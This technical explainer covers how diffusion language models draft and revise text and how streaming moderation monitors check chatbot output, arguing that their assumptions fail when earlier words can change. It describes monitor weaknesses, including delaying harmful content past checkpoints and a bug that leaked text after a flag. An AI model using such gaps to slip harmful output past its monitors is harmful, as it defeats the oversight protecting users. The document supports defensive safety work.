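# Streaming content moderation for text that is not written left to right

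## How diffusion language models write and revise text

Streaming content moderation means checking a chatbot's answer as it is being written and cutting it off if it turns harmful. Most moderation tools rely on text growing only at the end, with each word staying fixed once it appears. Diffusion language models instead draft many words at once and may replace any of them before the text is final.

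Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models. Such a model takes in everything written so far, computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a text $x$ with $L$ tokens is then a product over positions,

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}),$$

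in which each factor depends only on the tokens to the left. The model never goes back. If it gets something wrong, the best it can do is write a correction further on.

The argument for not writing text left to right is mostly about speed. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that an autoregressive model serving one person spends most of its time loading its weights from memory, and that a token takes nearly as long to produce for 1 user as for 256 users at once. Meanwhile, the processor's arithmetic units sit idle. A diffusion model uses that spare capacity to work on many positions of the same answer at once. The name comes from image generators, which start from visual static and remove the noise over repeated passes. In text generation, each pass is called a denoising step, and the text after each step is called a draft.

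### Masked diffusion

Early text diffusion models used a blank placeholder, the mask, as their noise. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training recipe. For each training text, the procedure picks a probability between 0 and 1 at random, masks each token with that probability, and trains the model to restore the masked tokens. Only the masked positions count towards the training loss.

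Writing an answer runs the same task from the far end, where everything is hidden:

1. The decoding procedure fills every position of the answer with a mask.
2. The model predicts a token for every masked position in one pass, using the prompt and any visible words on either side.
3. The procedure commits the predictions whose probability clears a threshold, meaning that it fixes them for good, and leaves the other positions masked.
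4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no masks remain.

Lowering the threshold lets the model fill in more tokens per pass and finish the answer sooner. But within a single pass, the model predicts each position without knowing which tokens the others will get. If a sentence could equally well name New York or Los Angeles, one pass may produce "New Angeles". In plain masked diffusion the mistake stays, because a token can't change once it has replaced a mask.

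Remasking is the usual way to correct words the model has already written. After each pass, the procedure checks the probability that the model now assigns to each visible word. If that probability is at or below a threshold, the procedure masks the word again, and the model refills the position in the next pass. A word revised this way is therefore always masked before it is replaced. Some safety methods use the same operation to remove unsafe words.

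Remasking does not always catch the wrong words. Zhang and colleagues took working Python programs, swapped one to five tokens for others of the same kind (one comparison operator for another, say), and kept only the programs that then failed their tests. They gave these to three public masked models and let each one remask and refill tokens. When a program had a single wrong token, one round repaired between 14% and 78% of programs, depending on the model. The wrong token was the model's least confident position in fewer than one program in five. The success rate of one model, Dream-7B, fell from 78% after one round to 73% after four.

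Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the model is trained. Because the loss ignores visible tokens, training never teaches the model to give a wrong visible word a low probability. When they trained the model further with some visible tokens randomly corrupted, and had it restore those too, it got better at locating the planted errors. The percentages probably don't carry over to chat prose, which is very different from short programs with planted bugs. But in chat too, a procedure that allows words to change probably doesn't ensure that the wrong words are the ones that change.

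### DiffusionGemma: random words in place of masks

In June 2026, Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open-weights model made by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the method. The model starts from a block (or "canvas") of 256 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and refines the whole block over at most 48 denoising steps. This approach is called uniform-noise diffusion, and it uses no masks.

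The sampler, the part of the procedure that decides what goes into the next draft, relies on entropy. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as more candidates share it. At each step the model produces a prediction for all 256 positions, and the sampler draws one candidate token per position from those predictions. It then ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts candidates from the top of the ranking until a small budget runs out. Every position further down gets a new random token. For position $i$, the next draft is

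$$x_{t-\Delta t}^{\,i}=\begin{cases}x_D^{\,i} & \text{if } i\in U,\\[2pt] \tilde{x}^{\,i}\ \text{drawn uniformly from } \mathcal{V} & \text{if } i\notin U.\end{cases}$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down towards 0 in steps of $\Delta t = 1/48$, $x_D^{\,i}$ is the candidate token, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $U$ is the set of accepted positions. If $e_1\le e_2\le\dots$ are the entropies in ranked order, $U$ contains the first $k$ positions, where

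$$k=\max\Big\{m:\ \sum_{j=1}^{m-1}e_j\le 0.1\Big\}.$$

The sum leaves out the last position it admits, so at least one candidate gets through at every step, however uncertain.

The entropy budget of 0.1 is tight. If every position's prediction put 99% on one token and 1% on a single alternative, each would have an entropy of about 0.056 (using natural logarithms), and the sampler would accept only two positions. At 99.9%, the entropy is about 0.008 and the sampler would accept thirteen. Early drafts are therefore mostly noise, and the sampler accepts most of the block late, when nearly every prediction is close to certain.

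In the sampler, an accepted token also "binds for one step only" (Shen, Ku and colleagues, 2026, *One Block Ahead*). At the next step the model predicts all 256 positions again, and the sampler may replace the accepted token with a different one or with noise. *DiffusionGemma*, the launch post by O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), simplifies this when it describes the model as "locking in correct tokens" from pass to pass.

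A second channel, called self-conditioning, keeps the process from starting over at each step. After each step, the model converts its full set of predictions, including the less likely tokens, into vectors and feeds them into the next step alongside the draft. Even if a position has just received a random token, the next step therefore still has some information about what the model had predicted there.

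Refinement stops before the 48th step if the average entropy across the block is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is unchanged from the previous step. A block takes about 12 steps on average, but this varies with the task, from about 9 on grade-school arithmetic to 17 on competitive programming. In two of the report's examples with rigidly structured output, the model finishes in two or three steps.

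The sampler handles two texts at every step, and anyone who wants to inspect drafts has to choose which to read. The first is the working text, which has noise in the rejected positions and feeds into the next step. The second consists of the most likely token at each position, and the sampler outputs this text when it stops. The two can differ right up to the end. An average entropy of 0.005 over 256 positions adds up to 1.28, almost thirteen times the acceptance budget, so a block can finish while parts of the working text are still random.

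### One sentence in four drafts

In this small, invented example, a user asks for one fact about a museum's Sunday hours, and the model refines a block of seven positions, where each token is a whole word. Brackets mark the noise.

| Draft | Working text | What the step did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The museum [violet] [seldom] [tax] on Sundays | Accepted four words, put random words in the other positions |
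| 2 | The museum opens at [lamp] on Sundays | Accepted "opens" and "at", drew new noise for the last gap |
| 3 | The museum opens at four on Sundays | Accepted "four" |
| 4 | The museum closes at four on Sundays | Replaced "opens", which had become unlikely next to "four" |

The third draft is a complete, fluent sentence, but it is wrong on the point the user asked about. Plain masked diffusion would have stopped there, because every position had a word and no word could change. DiffusionGemma stops only after making the same prediction twice in a row, so the sampler continues, and the late appearance of "four" leads it to correct a word two places to the left.

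The brackets were added to help the reader. Without them, "violet" in the first draft would look like any other word. A masked draft shows which positions are still empty, but in uniform-noise diffusion every position holds a real token from the first step. Shen and colleagues observe that you cannot tell from the tokens alone how far a block has progressed.

The technical report includes a real trace that follows the same pattern. The developers asked for the value of $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$, with the answer before the reasoning. The autoregressive Gemma 4 opened with −1, worked through the arithmetic to −25, and then had to add a correction at the bottom, with the −1 still at the top. DiffusionGemma also favored −1 at first, but its leading prediction changed to −15 one step later, and it settled on the correct answer, −25, within five steps in all.

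### Answers longer than one block

When every position in a model can influence every other, changing one affects the computation at all of them. Shen and colleagues note that such a model can't reuse earlier computation or vary the length of its output. Block-by-block generation avoids both limitations. The model finishes refining one fixed-length block of text before it starts the next.

When DiffusionGemma finishes a block, it runs one more pass over the text from left to right and adds the result to a cache that holds the prompt and all earlier blocks. The next block starts from 256 new random tokens. While writing it, the model can draw on the cache but can't alter it; the technical report describes tokens in earlier blocks as "permanently frozen". A long answer therefore grows from left to right in blocks of 256 tokens, with no fixed order inside each block.

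This behavior also depends on the software that runs the model. Shen and colleagues built a decoder for DiffusionGemma that starts refining the next block while the current one is still changing. The next block can draw on the current one, but not the reverse, and the blocks still commit in order. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the method raised output from 15.6 to 22.3 tokens per pass and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. With this decoder, up to 512 positions can still be changing at once.

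### How long a word stays changeable

For a moderator, the practical difference between these systems is the moment at which a word becomes final. There are three possibilities.

| A word can change | Decoding procedure |
|---|---|
| Never, once written | Plain masked diffusion |
| Until its block is committed | DiffusionGemma; masked diffusion with remasking inside the block; LLaDA 2.1 in its basic setting |
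| Even after its block is complete | LLaDA 2.1 with Multiple Block Editing |

LLaDA 2.1 appears twice because finality belongs to the decoding procedure, and an operator can change that without touching the model's weights. The model comes from the Chinese company Ant Group, in versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, start from masked diffusion and add a way to swap one visible token for another directly, with no blank in between. Write $v$ for the most likely token at a given position and $P(v)$ for the probability that the model gives it. After one step the position holds

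$$\begin{cases}v & \text{if it was masked and } P(v)>\tau_{\text{mask}},\\[2pt] v & \text{if it held a different token and } P(v)>\tau_{\text{edit}},\\[2pt] \text{whatever it held before} & \text{in all other cases.}\end{cases}$$

The model has separate thresholds for filling a blank, $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, and for replacing a word, $\tau_{\text{edit}}$. To make its edits useful, it is trained to restore the original text both where tokens have been masked and where random tokens have replaced them. This is similar to the fix Zhang and colleagues found for remasking.

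Editing is meant to speed up generation, because a procedure that can correct a word later can write it earlier and on weaker evidence. The "Speedy Mode" lowers $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ and relies on later edits to fix mistakes. In that mode the larger model produces 5.9 tokens per pass, against 3.1 for its predecessor LLaDA 2.0, with almost the same average benchmark score (72.3 against 72.4). A more cautious "Quality Mode" produces 3.6 tokens per pass and scores 73.5. The drawback of the faster mode is that anyone reading the text as it is generated will see some doubtful words that are later replaced.

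How far back LLaDA 2.1 can edit depends on the setting. In the basic setting described by Bie and colleagues, the model writes and edits within a single block, and edits stop once that block is finalized. With Multiple Block Editing, the model can also return to earlier blocks and revise them in light of newer ones, so a completed block may still change. The LLaDA 2.1 report doesn't specify how many blocks back an edit may go or when an earlier block becomes final.

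In Speedy Mode, the option raised the larger model's average score over ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7 but reduced its speed from 5.8 to 5.1 tokens per pass. The gains were bigger on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (63.3 to 70.0) and on logic puzzles (84.2 to 88.2), which gives developers who care about hard reasoning a reason to switch it on. The smaller model gained less, about 0.6 points on average.

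### Models in use in late 2026

The leading commercial diffusion language models are Inception's Mercury family. Mercury 2.5 ran at 1,107 tokens per second, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Its successor, Mercury 3, came out in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* gives its speed as 1,068 tokens per second and lists voice and chat support, live tutoring, data engineering and web navigation among the ways early customers use it. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that the chief executive calls the output "almost instant".

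Anyone can download and run DiffusionGemma and LLaDA 2.1. Developers have adapted DiffusionGemma for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag still recommend the ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most. The gap is considerable on hard problems. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 and Gemma 4 scored 88.3. Bie and colleagues describe LLaDA 2.1 as experimental.

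| Model | Tokens per second | Conditions and source |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 1,479 | One NVIDIA H100 chip, seven benchmarks; *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* |
| DiffusionGemma | 2,375 | One newer NVIDIA GB300 chip, ten benchmarks, denoising time only; Shen and colleagues |
| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | NVIDIA chips; Inception |
| Mercury 2 | 600 | Public API, high reasoning effort; *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* |
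| LLaDA 2.1, 100 billion parameters | 892 on a coding test, 248 on instruction following | Speedy Mode, reduced numerical precision; Bie and colleagues |
| LLaDA 2.1, 100 billion parameters | 375 | Eight NVIDIA B200 chips, seven benchmarks; *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 (autoregressive) | 303 | One NVIDIA H100 chip, with a standard speed-up; *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* |

These rows mix hardware, tasks and ways of counting, so they give a rough ordering at most. Real use adds overhead too. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, timed a hosted copy of the model from the outside and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, a little under 550 per second. DiffusionGemma's speed advantage also depends on light traffic. At around 32 simultaneous requests per chip, autoregressive models begin to produce more text in total, because batching requests uses the idle capacity that diffusion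 relies on.

A denoising step of DiffusionGemma takes about 13.6 milliseconds on an H100, so a block that needs the average 12 steps remains a draft that can still change for roughly a sixth of a second. Any check on the drafts has to fit into that time or it will slow the model down.

It is harder to tell how final Mercury's words are. Zhang and colleagues classify the original 2025 version as a masked model, but customers can use Mercury only through an API, so they can't inspect how the current version commits its words. Inception has also offered an option to stream Mercury's drafts while they are still changing.

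## How streaming moderation follows text that only grows

A company that checks its chatbot's answers can hold each answer until a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, has classified it as safe. Or it can show the answer as it is generated and withdraw it if the guard model flags it as unsafe. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, answers averaged about 607 tokens (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). At 80 tokens per second, holding an answer of that length makes the user wait about seven and a half seconds before seeing any of it. Showing the answer as it is generated avoids this wait, but the user may copy a dangerous instruction before the company withdraws it.

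Cloud providers let customers choose whether to scan text before or after sending it. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, defaults to a synchronous mode that collects one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before sending them. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this mode as slower but more accurate. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters.

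Microsoft's guide to *content streaming* describes a similar pair of modes for the GPT models Microsoft hosts. The default mode buffers text and releases it in chunks. The alternative, "Asynchronous Filter", doesn't buffer text, and its warnings can lag by up to about 1,000 characters, or around 170 English words.

Buffering in chunks reduces the wait from a whole answer to about a sentence. It only works if the guard model can judge an answer from the part written so far, which is called prefix moderation. The older method, full detection, judges an answer only once it is complete.

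A company could also screen the user's question instead of the answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, show that this would block many questions that models answer harmlessly. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weights models. The source datasets labeled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful answer from any model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. Whether an exchange is harmful depends heavily on which model answers, which a filter that reads only the question can't account for.

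### The Streaming Content Monitor

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that guard models trained on complete answers work poorly as prefix moderators, which check an answer again each time it grows. The largest detector they trained, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, correctly passed 93% of benign answers when it judged them whole, but only 63% when it judged them token by token. It had learned from finished text, and checking an unfinished answer at every token gave it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. They therefore built the Streaming Content Monitor, which is trained on incomplete answers from the start.

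That requires training data showing where in an answer the harm lies. Li and colleagues collected about 43,600 answers, each with one label for the whole text. Most came from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and the rest from a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training. To label individual words, they first compared how likely each word was under the aligned and uncensored versions of a model, and then asked a strong language model to point out the harmful words. Neither method gave sensible labels, so they settled on a rule:

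1. A language model labels each sentence as harmful or benign.
2. The researchers discard answers whose sentence labels contradict the overall label, such as a "harmful" answer with no harmful sentence.
3. In each harmful sentence, every noun, verb and adjective counts as harmful. All other words count as benign.

The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on every word. The labeling rule is crude. For example, in "Wait until the family leaves, then break the kitchen window", it would mark "family" and "kitchen" as well as "break". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also miss subtler kinds of harm. The harmful words are spread fairly evenly along the answers, so a model can't score well just by learning where harm usually appears.

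The monitor itself is a Qwen2.5 model with its output layer replaced by two scorers. For each token $t_i$, the token scorer estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, given the prompt $\mathcal{P}$ and the text so far:

$$c_i=P(\text{harmful}\mid \mathcal{P},t_1,\dots,t_i).$$

The holistic scorer makes a single estimate, $c_{\text{hol}}$, at the last token, when the whole answer is visible. It is used only during training. Both scorers use the same internal representations, so what the holistic scorer learns about how answers end also shapes the features that the token scorer uses partway through an answer.

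Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses,

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{tok}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{hol}}+\beta L_{\text{logic}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights. The first two losses compare each scorer's output with the labels. The third is the logical consistency loss, which ties the two scorers together with a simple rule: if an answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful. With $c_{\max}$ as the highest token score in the answer,

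$$L_{\text{logic}}=-\log\left(1-c_{\text{hol}}+c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\max}\right).$$

Suppose the holistic scorer gives an answer 0.9 and no token scores above 0.1. The expression in brackets is then 0.19, and the loss is 1.66. If one token rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. In the reverse error, where the holistic score is 0.05 and one token scores 0.9, the loss is only 0.005. This term trains the monitor to find the harm in harmful answers, but the monitor has to learn from the token labels not to flag benign ones.

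In use, the monitor runs alongside the chatbot and scores each token as it appears. Li and colleagues call their stopping rule "delay-k". The system ends the answer at the first token $i$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbb{1}[c_j\ge\theta]\ \ge\ k,$$

that is, once $k$ tokens have scored at or above a threshold $\theta$. With $k=1$, a single suspicious word is enough. As $k$ rises, precision (the share of stopped answers that really are harmful) climbs from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers that the monitor stops) falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

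The count of flagged tokens never goes down, so longer answers tend to collect more false flags. If the monitor wrongly flagged one token in 200, a benign answer of 1,000 tokens would collect about five.

Li and colleagues tested the monitor on a tenth of FineHarm held out from training. They report macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for harmful answers and another for benign answers, then averages the two.

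| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary detector, whole answer | Ordinary detector, token by token | Streaming Content Monitor | Monitor without the logic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 | 92.5 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 | 96.1 |

At every model size, the monitor scores above 95 and roughly matches or beats full detection. Its lead is clear at 7 billion parameters, partly because the ordinary detector did worse at that size than at smaller ones. On average, the monitor stops a harmful answer after 18% of the tokens, and it catches about half of harmful answers within the first 10%.

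The best argument for prefix moderation is that a monitor can cut off most of a harmful answer before the chatbot writes it, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the 18% figure applies only to harmful answers, because the monitor has to read a benign answer to the end. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a typical stop comes after roughly 75 words. The user has already seen those words unless the company buffers them.

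The monitor's accuracy also drops on other people's data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, ran the 7-billion-parameter version on three public benchmarks of chatbot answers and measured an average F1 of 74.5 for the unsafe class. On FineHarm the equivalent figure was 97.2.

### When the verdict should come

Later systems differ in what they look for in an unfinished answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that looks for the point where the text becomes unsafe. It labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe.

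To find the first unsafe token in a training answer, the developers cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Continuations alone would exaggerate the risk, because some models end up writing harmful text after almost any opening. So a second model read only the words up to that token, and the token counted only if this model also judged them unsafe. Every token from the first confirmed one onward received the whole answer's label.

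In deployment, the system acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. Isolated false flags therefore don't trigger it, however long the answer is, whereas they could add up in a running count.

Qwen3Guard is slightly less accurate when it judges partial text. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version averages an F1 of 81.1, against 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers, and the streaming monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence in 86% of them. Harm is harder to locate in answers that include the model's reasoning, because the reasoning is long and loosely structured. In about two-thirds of 569 such answers, the monitor detected the harm within 128 tokens.

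Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that waiting for the text to become unsafe is waiting too long. Take the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". Nothing in it is dangerous yet, so a monitor looking for the boundary may well call it safe. Their system, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For a prompt $x$ and the text so far $y_{\le t}$, its training target is

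$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{O}\big(x,\;y_{\le t}\,\Vert\,\tilde y^{(m)}\big),$$

where each $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is a sampled continuation, $\Vert$ joins it to the existing text, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a guard model that scores the completed answer from 0 to 1. Kavumba and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four models. If 12 of the 16 were fully harmful and the others harmless, the target would be 0.75. Nobody has to decide exactly where the harm begins, and because the targets belong to pieces of text, developers can reuse them for guard models that split words into tokens differently.

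On the same 813 answers, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9% altogether. The matching Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Kavumba and colleagues also report F1 scores of 97.5 and 95.9, but every answer in the set is harmful, so there can be no false alarms and F1 depends only on the share of answers each system caught.

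The test also measures little about how well a model catches harm that emerges later, because in 91% of these answers the first sentence is already unsafe. Nor does it penalize flagging an answer too soon. The evidence that StreamGuard doesn't simply flag too readily comes from XSTest, which includes benign answers full of alarming words. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of the benign answers, about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4.6%.

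Fang and colleagues regard early stopping as a fault. They asked annotators to mark the harmful tokens in 300 answers, then compared the position of the first marked token with the point where each monitor stopped the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to stop before the harm appeared. Fang and colleagues blame token-level training, which they say teaches a model to react to individual words instead of the meaning of the passage.

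Their own system, NExT-Guard, uses no token labels. It starts from the idea that a guard model for complete answers must already build up its judgment word by word, so the warning signs should be visible inside it. To read them, NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The setup has three steps:

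1. Run a set of safe and unsafe examples through the guard model and record each feature's strongest activation in each example.
2. Score every feature $j$ by how well it separates the two groups, $s_j=(\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}})/(\sigma_{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_{\text{safe}})$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation in each group, and keep the top features, typically 32.
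3. While the chatbot writes, add up the activations of those features at each token, weighted by $s_j$, and stop the answer if the total passes a threshold.

These activations belong to the guard model, so NExT-Guard works with any chatbot whose text it can read. Monitors that read the chatbot's own activations need access to its internals and, as Kavumba and colleagues point out, don't transfer easily to other models.

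NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three benchmarks of chatbot answers, against 77.0 for the best competing streaming monitor. The lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the competitor 63.7. The two were nearly level on Aegis 2.0 (82.9 and 82.7), and NExT-Guard was behind on BeaverTails (81.2 against 84.6).

Stopping an answer before it turns harmful is the best possible outcome. Early stopping becomes a problem when the same trigger also fires on harmless answers. The 300 answers can't show how often that happens, because Fang and colleagues chose them for having harmful passages that were easy to locate. The XSTest results suggest that Qwen3Guard-Stream has this problem to a modest degree.

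### Checking sentences instead of tokens

Checking every token also means judging many half-finished phrases. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks once per sentence. A buffer collects the chatbot's tokens until a sentence is complete. While the chatbot writes the next sentence, the guard model reads everything written so far, and the buffer releases the finished sentence only if the verdict is safe. The user sees only checked text, about one sentence late.

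Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a training set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut harmful answers at many points around the first unsafe sentence to give the guard model many examples from before and after the answer became unsafe. Adding partial answers to the training data raised the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark.

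Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. Yu and colleagues ran other guard models through the same tests. These are the averages:

| Guard model | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard (made for complete answers) | 80.1% | 22.3% |
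| Qwen3Guard, complete-answer version | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions but no special training | 66.3% | 17.8% |

The two guard models made for complete answers caught a good share of the harm but wrongly flagged around a fifth of safe answers, much as Li and colleagues found with their ordinary detectors. GPT-5.5, a far larger general-purpose model, did no better, so training on partial answers seems to matter more than size. SentGuard has an advantage, though, because one of the five benchmarks is StreamSafe's own test set.

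The buffer adds little delay as long as the guard model checks chunks faster than the chatbot writes them. One SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds, and the average test answer has 16 sentence chunks of about ten tokens each. If the chatbot paused for every check, the delay would total 576 milliseconds. When the checks run while the chatbot writes, only the last one adds delay, so the total is 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the chatbot writes chunks faster than the guard model can check them, and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues got these figures by replaying stored answers at set speeds. At Mercury 3's speed, a ten-token chunk takes about 9 milliseconds to write, a quarter of the time one check takes.

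Mishra and colleagues studied an even sparser schedule, with checks at only a few fixed points. They fine-tuned five classifiers on complete answers from the seven models in their study, then tested them on prefixes from 0% to 100% of each answer, in steps of 10%. They scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which shows how well it ranks the rare harmful answers above the rest. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.04, because only 3.6% of the test answers are harmful.

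The best classifier, a fine-tuned Llama Guard, scored 0.885 on complete answers (F1 of 0.807). It scored about 0.05 when it saw only the prompt and about 0.78 after it had seen 30% of the answer. At that point, the five classifiers had reached 85% to 95% of their full-answer scores.

This looks more encouraging for ordinary detectors than the results of Li and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Mishra and colleagues score each prefix length separately, so false alarms at different points don't add up. In a live system, any single alarm ends the answer. They did not run their stopping rule from start to finish, so we don't know how many safe answers it would cut off or how much harmful text would get out before it stopped an answer.

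The early signal may also be fairly shallow. A chatbot tends to open with "I can't help" when it refuses and "Sure! Here is" when it complies, so a classifier can be fairly accurate just by telling these openings apart. Mishra and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the checks could ask for a harmless introduction or delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint.

### Harmful text that gets out before the stop

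High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a monitor stops an answer soon enough. Sharma and colleagues directly checked whether Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. This system is a pair of guard models that screen the user's input and the chatbot's output. The output classifier scores every token as it arrives and halts the answer when a score passes a threshold, although Li and colleagues incorrectly list the system among those that need the complete answer.

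Its training target is whether the full answer will be harmful, and every prefix gets that same label. Kavumba and colleagues object to this kind of labeling because it marks innocent openings such as "The" as dangerous whenever harm follows. Sharma and colleagues also adapted the training to the fact that a stopped answer stays stopped. If $p_t$ is the classifier's score at token $t$, the score that they trained was

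$$\hat p_t=(1-\omega)\,p_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}p_\tau .$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By then, one high score early in an answer counts against all the text that follows, as it would in use, so the classifier learns to avoid brief spikes in its score on answers that turn out to be fine.

To check the timing, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 outputs from attempts to extract chemical-weapons information. The two classifiers together blocked 96.7% of them. When the output classifier had blocked an output, the researchers cut the text at the token that first crossed the threshold, leaving only what a user would have seen. Another language model then compared each fragment with the answer of a model without safeguards. It classified 117 fragments as harmful, so harmful text would have reached the user before the block in 1.17% of attempts.

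That is a strong result for the hardest kind of user, someone actively trying to break the system. But the figure is a share of all attempts, including those that the input classifier blocked before any answer existed. Late stops must make up at least 1.2% of the output classifier's own stops, and possibly much more. The system also never blocked 3.3% of the attempts, so misses may have been a bigger problem than late stops.

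Anthropic had invited 405 people to try to break an earlier version of the system for cash rewards, and one seemed to have found a method that worked on every question. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a bug in the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the flag.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) addresses this last step, the order of checking and sending. Its monitor looks for forbidden combinations of text patterns and withholds the chunk that would complete one, because nobody can recall text once it is sent. Even when text only grows, a match at its end can be provisional. A pattern for the whole word "cat" matches when the text so far ends in "cat", but the match disappears if the next chunk begins with "s". The monitor therefore keeps provisional matches separate from permanent ones.

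Frost proves that it always makes the same decision as a program that rereads the whole text after every chunk, however the text is divided. Tests on more than 200,000 cases found no disagreement. The guarantee covers only the listed patterns, so a paraphrase gets through.

### What these systems assume about text

All of these monitors were built for autoregressive models. They rely on four assumptions about how text arrives, and diffusion language models can break all four.

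1. *Past words are fixed.* A verdict on the first ten words stays valid because those words stay the same. The Streaming Content Monitor can keep a running count of harmful tokens because no flagged token ever disappears. Frost's proof defines the text at each point as the earlier chunks plus a new one, so only the very end can change its meaning.

2. *Writing order is reading order.* The first unsafe token in the text is also the first one the chatbot writes. Qwen3Guard's labels depend on this, since they mark everything after a certain token as unsafe. So do StreamGuard's forecasts, which come from continuing a finished beginning into an empty space.

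3. *Each word is read once.* Qwen3Guard-Stream never goes back to earlier tokens, so its total work grows in step with the length of the answer. A guard model that rereads everything after every 32 tokens would process 6,720 tokens to check an answer of 640.

4. *Stopping leaves a checked beginning.* When the monitor halts an answer, everything before the halt has already passed, so the company can leave it on the screen or build on it. CARE, a system that the Qwen team combined with Qwen3Guard-Stream, keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. When the monitor objects, CARE goes back to an earlier point and has the chatbot try again from there. In the Qwen team's test on harmful prompts, this raised the share of safe answers from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

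## What fails when earlier words can still change

Suppose a user asks how to clean a shower, and a diffusion language model refines a five-word answer. Bleach and vinegar together give off toxic chlorine gas, so a single word can determine whether the advice is safe. The table shows four drafts of each of two invented answers. Each word is one token, and brackets again mark noise.

| Draft | Answer A | Answer B |
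|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always [orbit] bleach with vinegar | Always mix bleach [piano] water |
| 2 | Always mix bleach with vinegar | Always mix bleach with water |
| 3 | [Tuesday] mix bleach with vinegar | Always mix bleach with [gravel] |
| 4 | Never mix bleach with vinegar | Always mix bleach with vinegar |

Answer A starts out dangerous and becomes a sensible warning, while Answer B starts out as ordinary advice about diluting bleach and becomes dangerous.

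### Verdicts that expire

A guard model that reads the second drafts should flag A and pass B. Those verdicts would be correct for the drafts but wrong for the final answers, because the text changes after the check. A more accurate guard model would make the same two errors.

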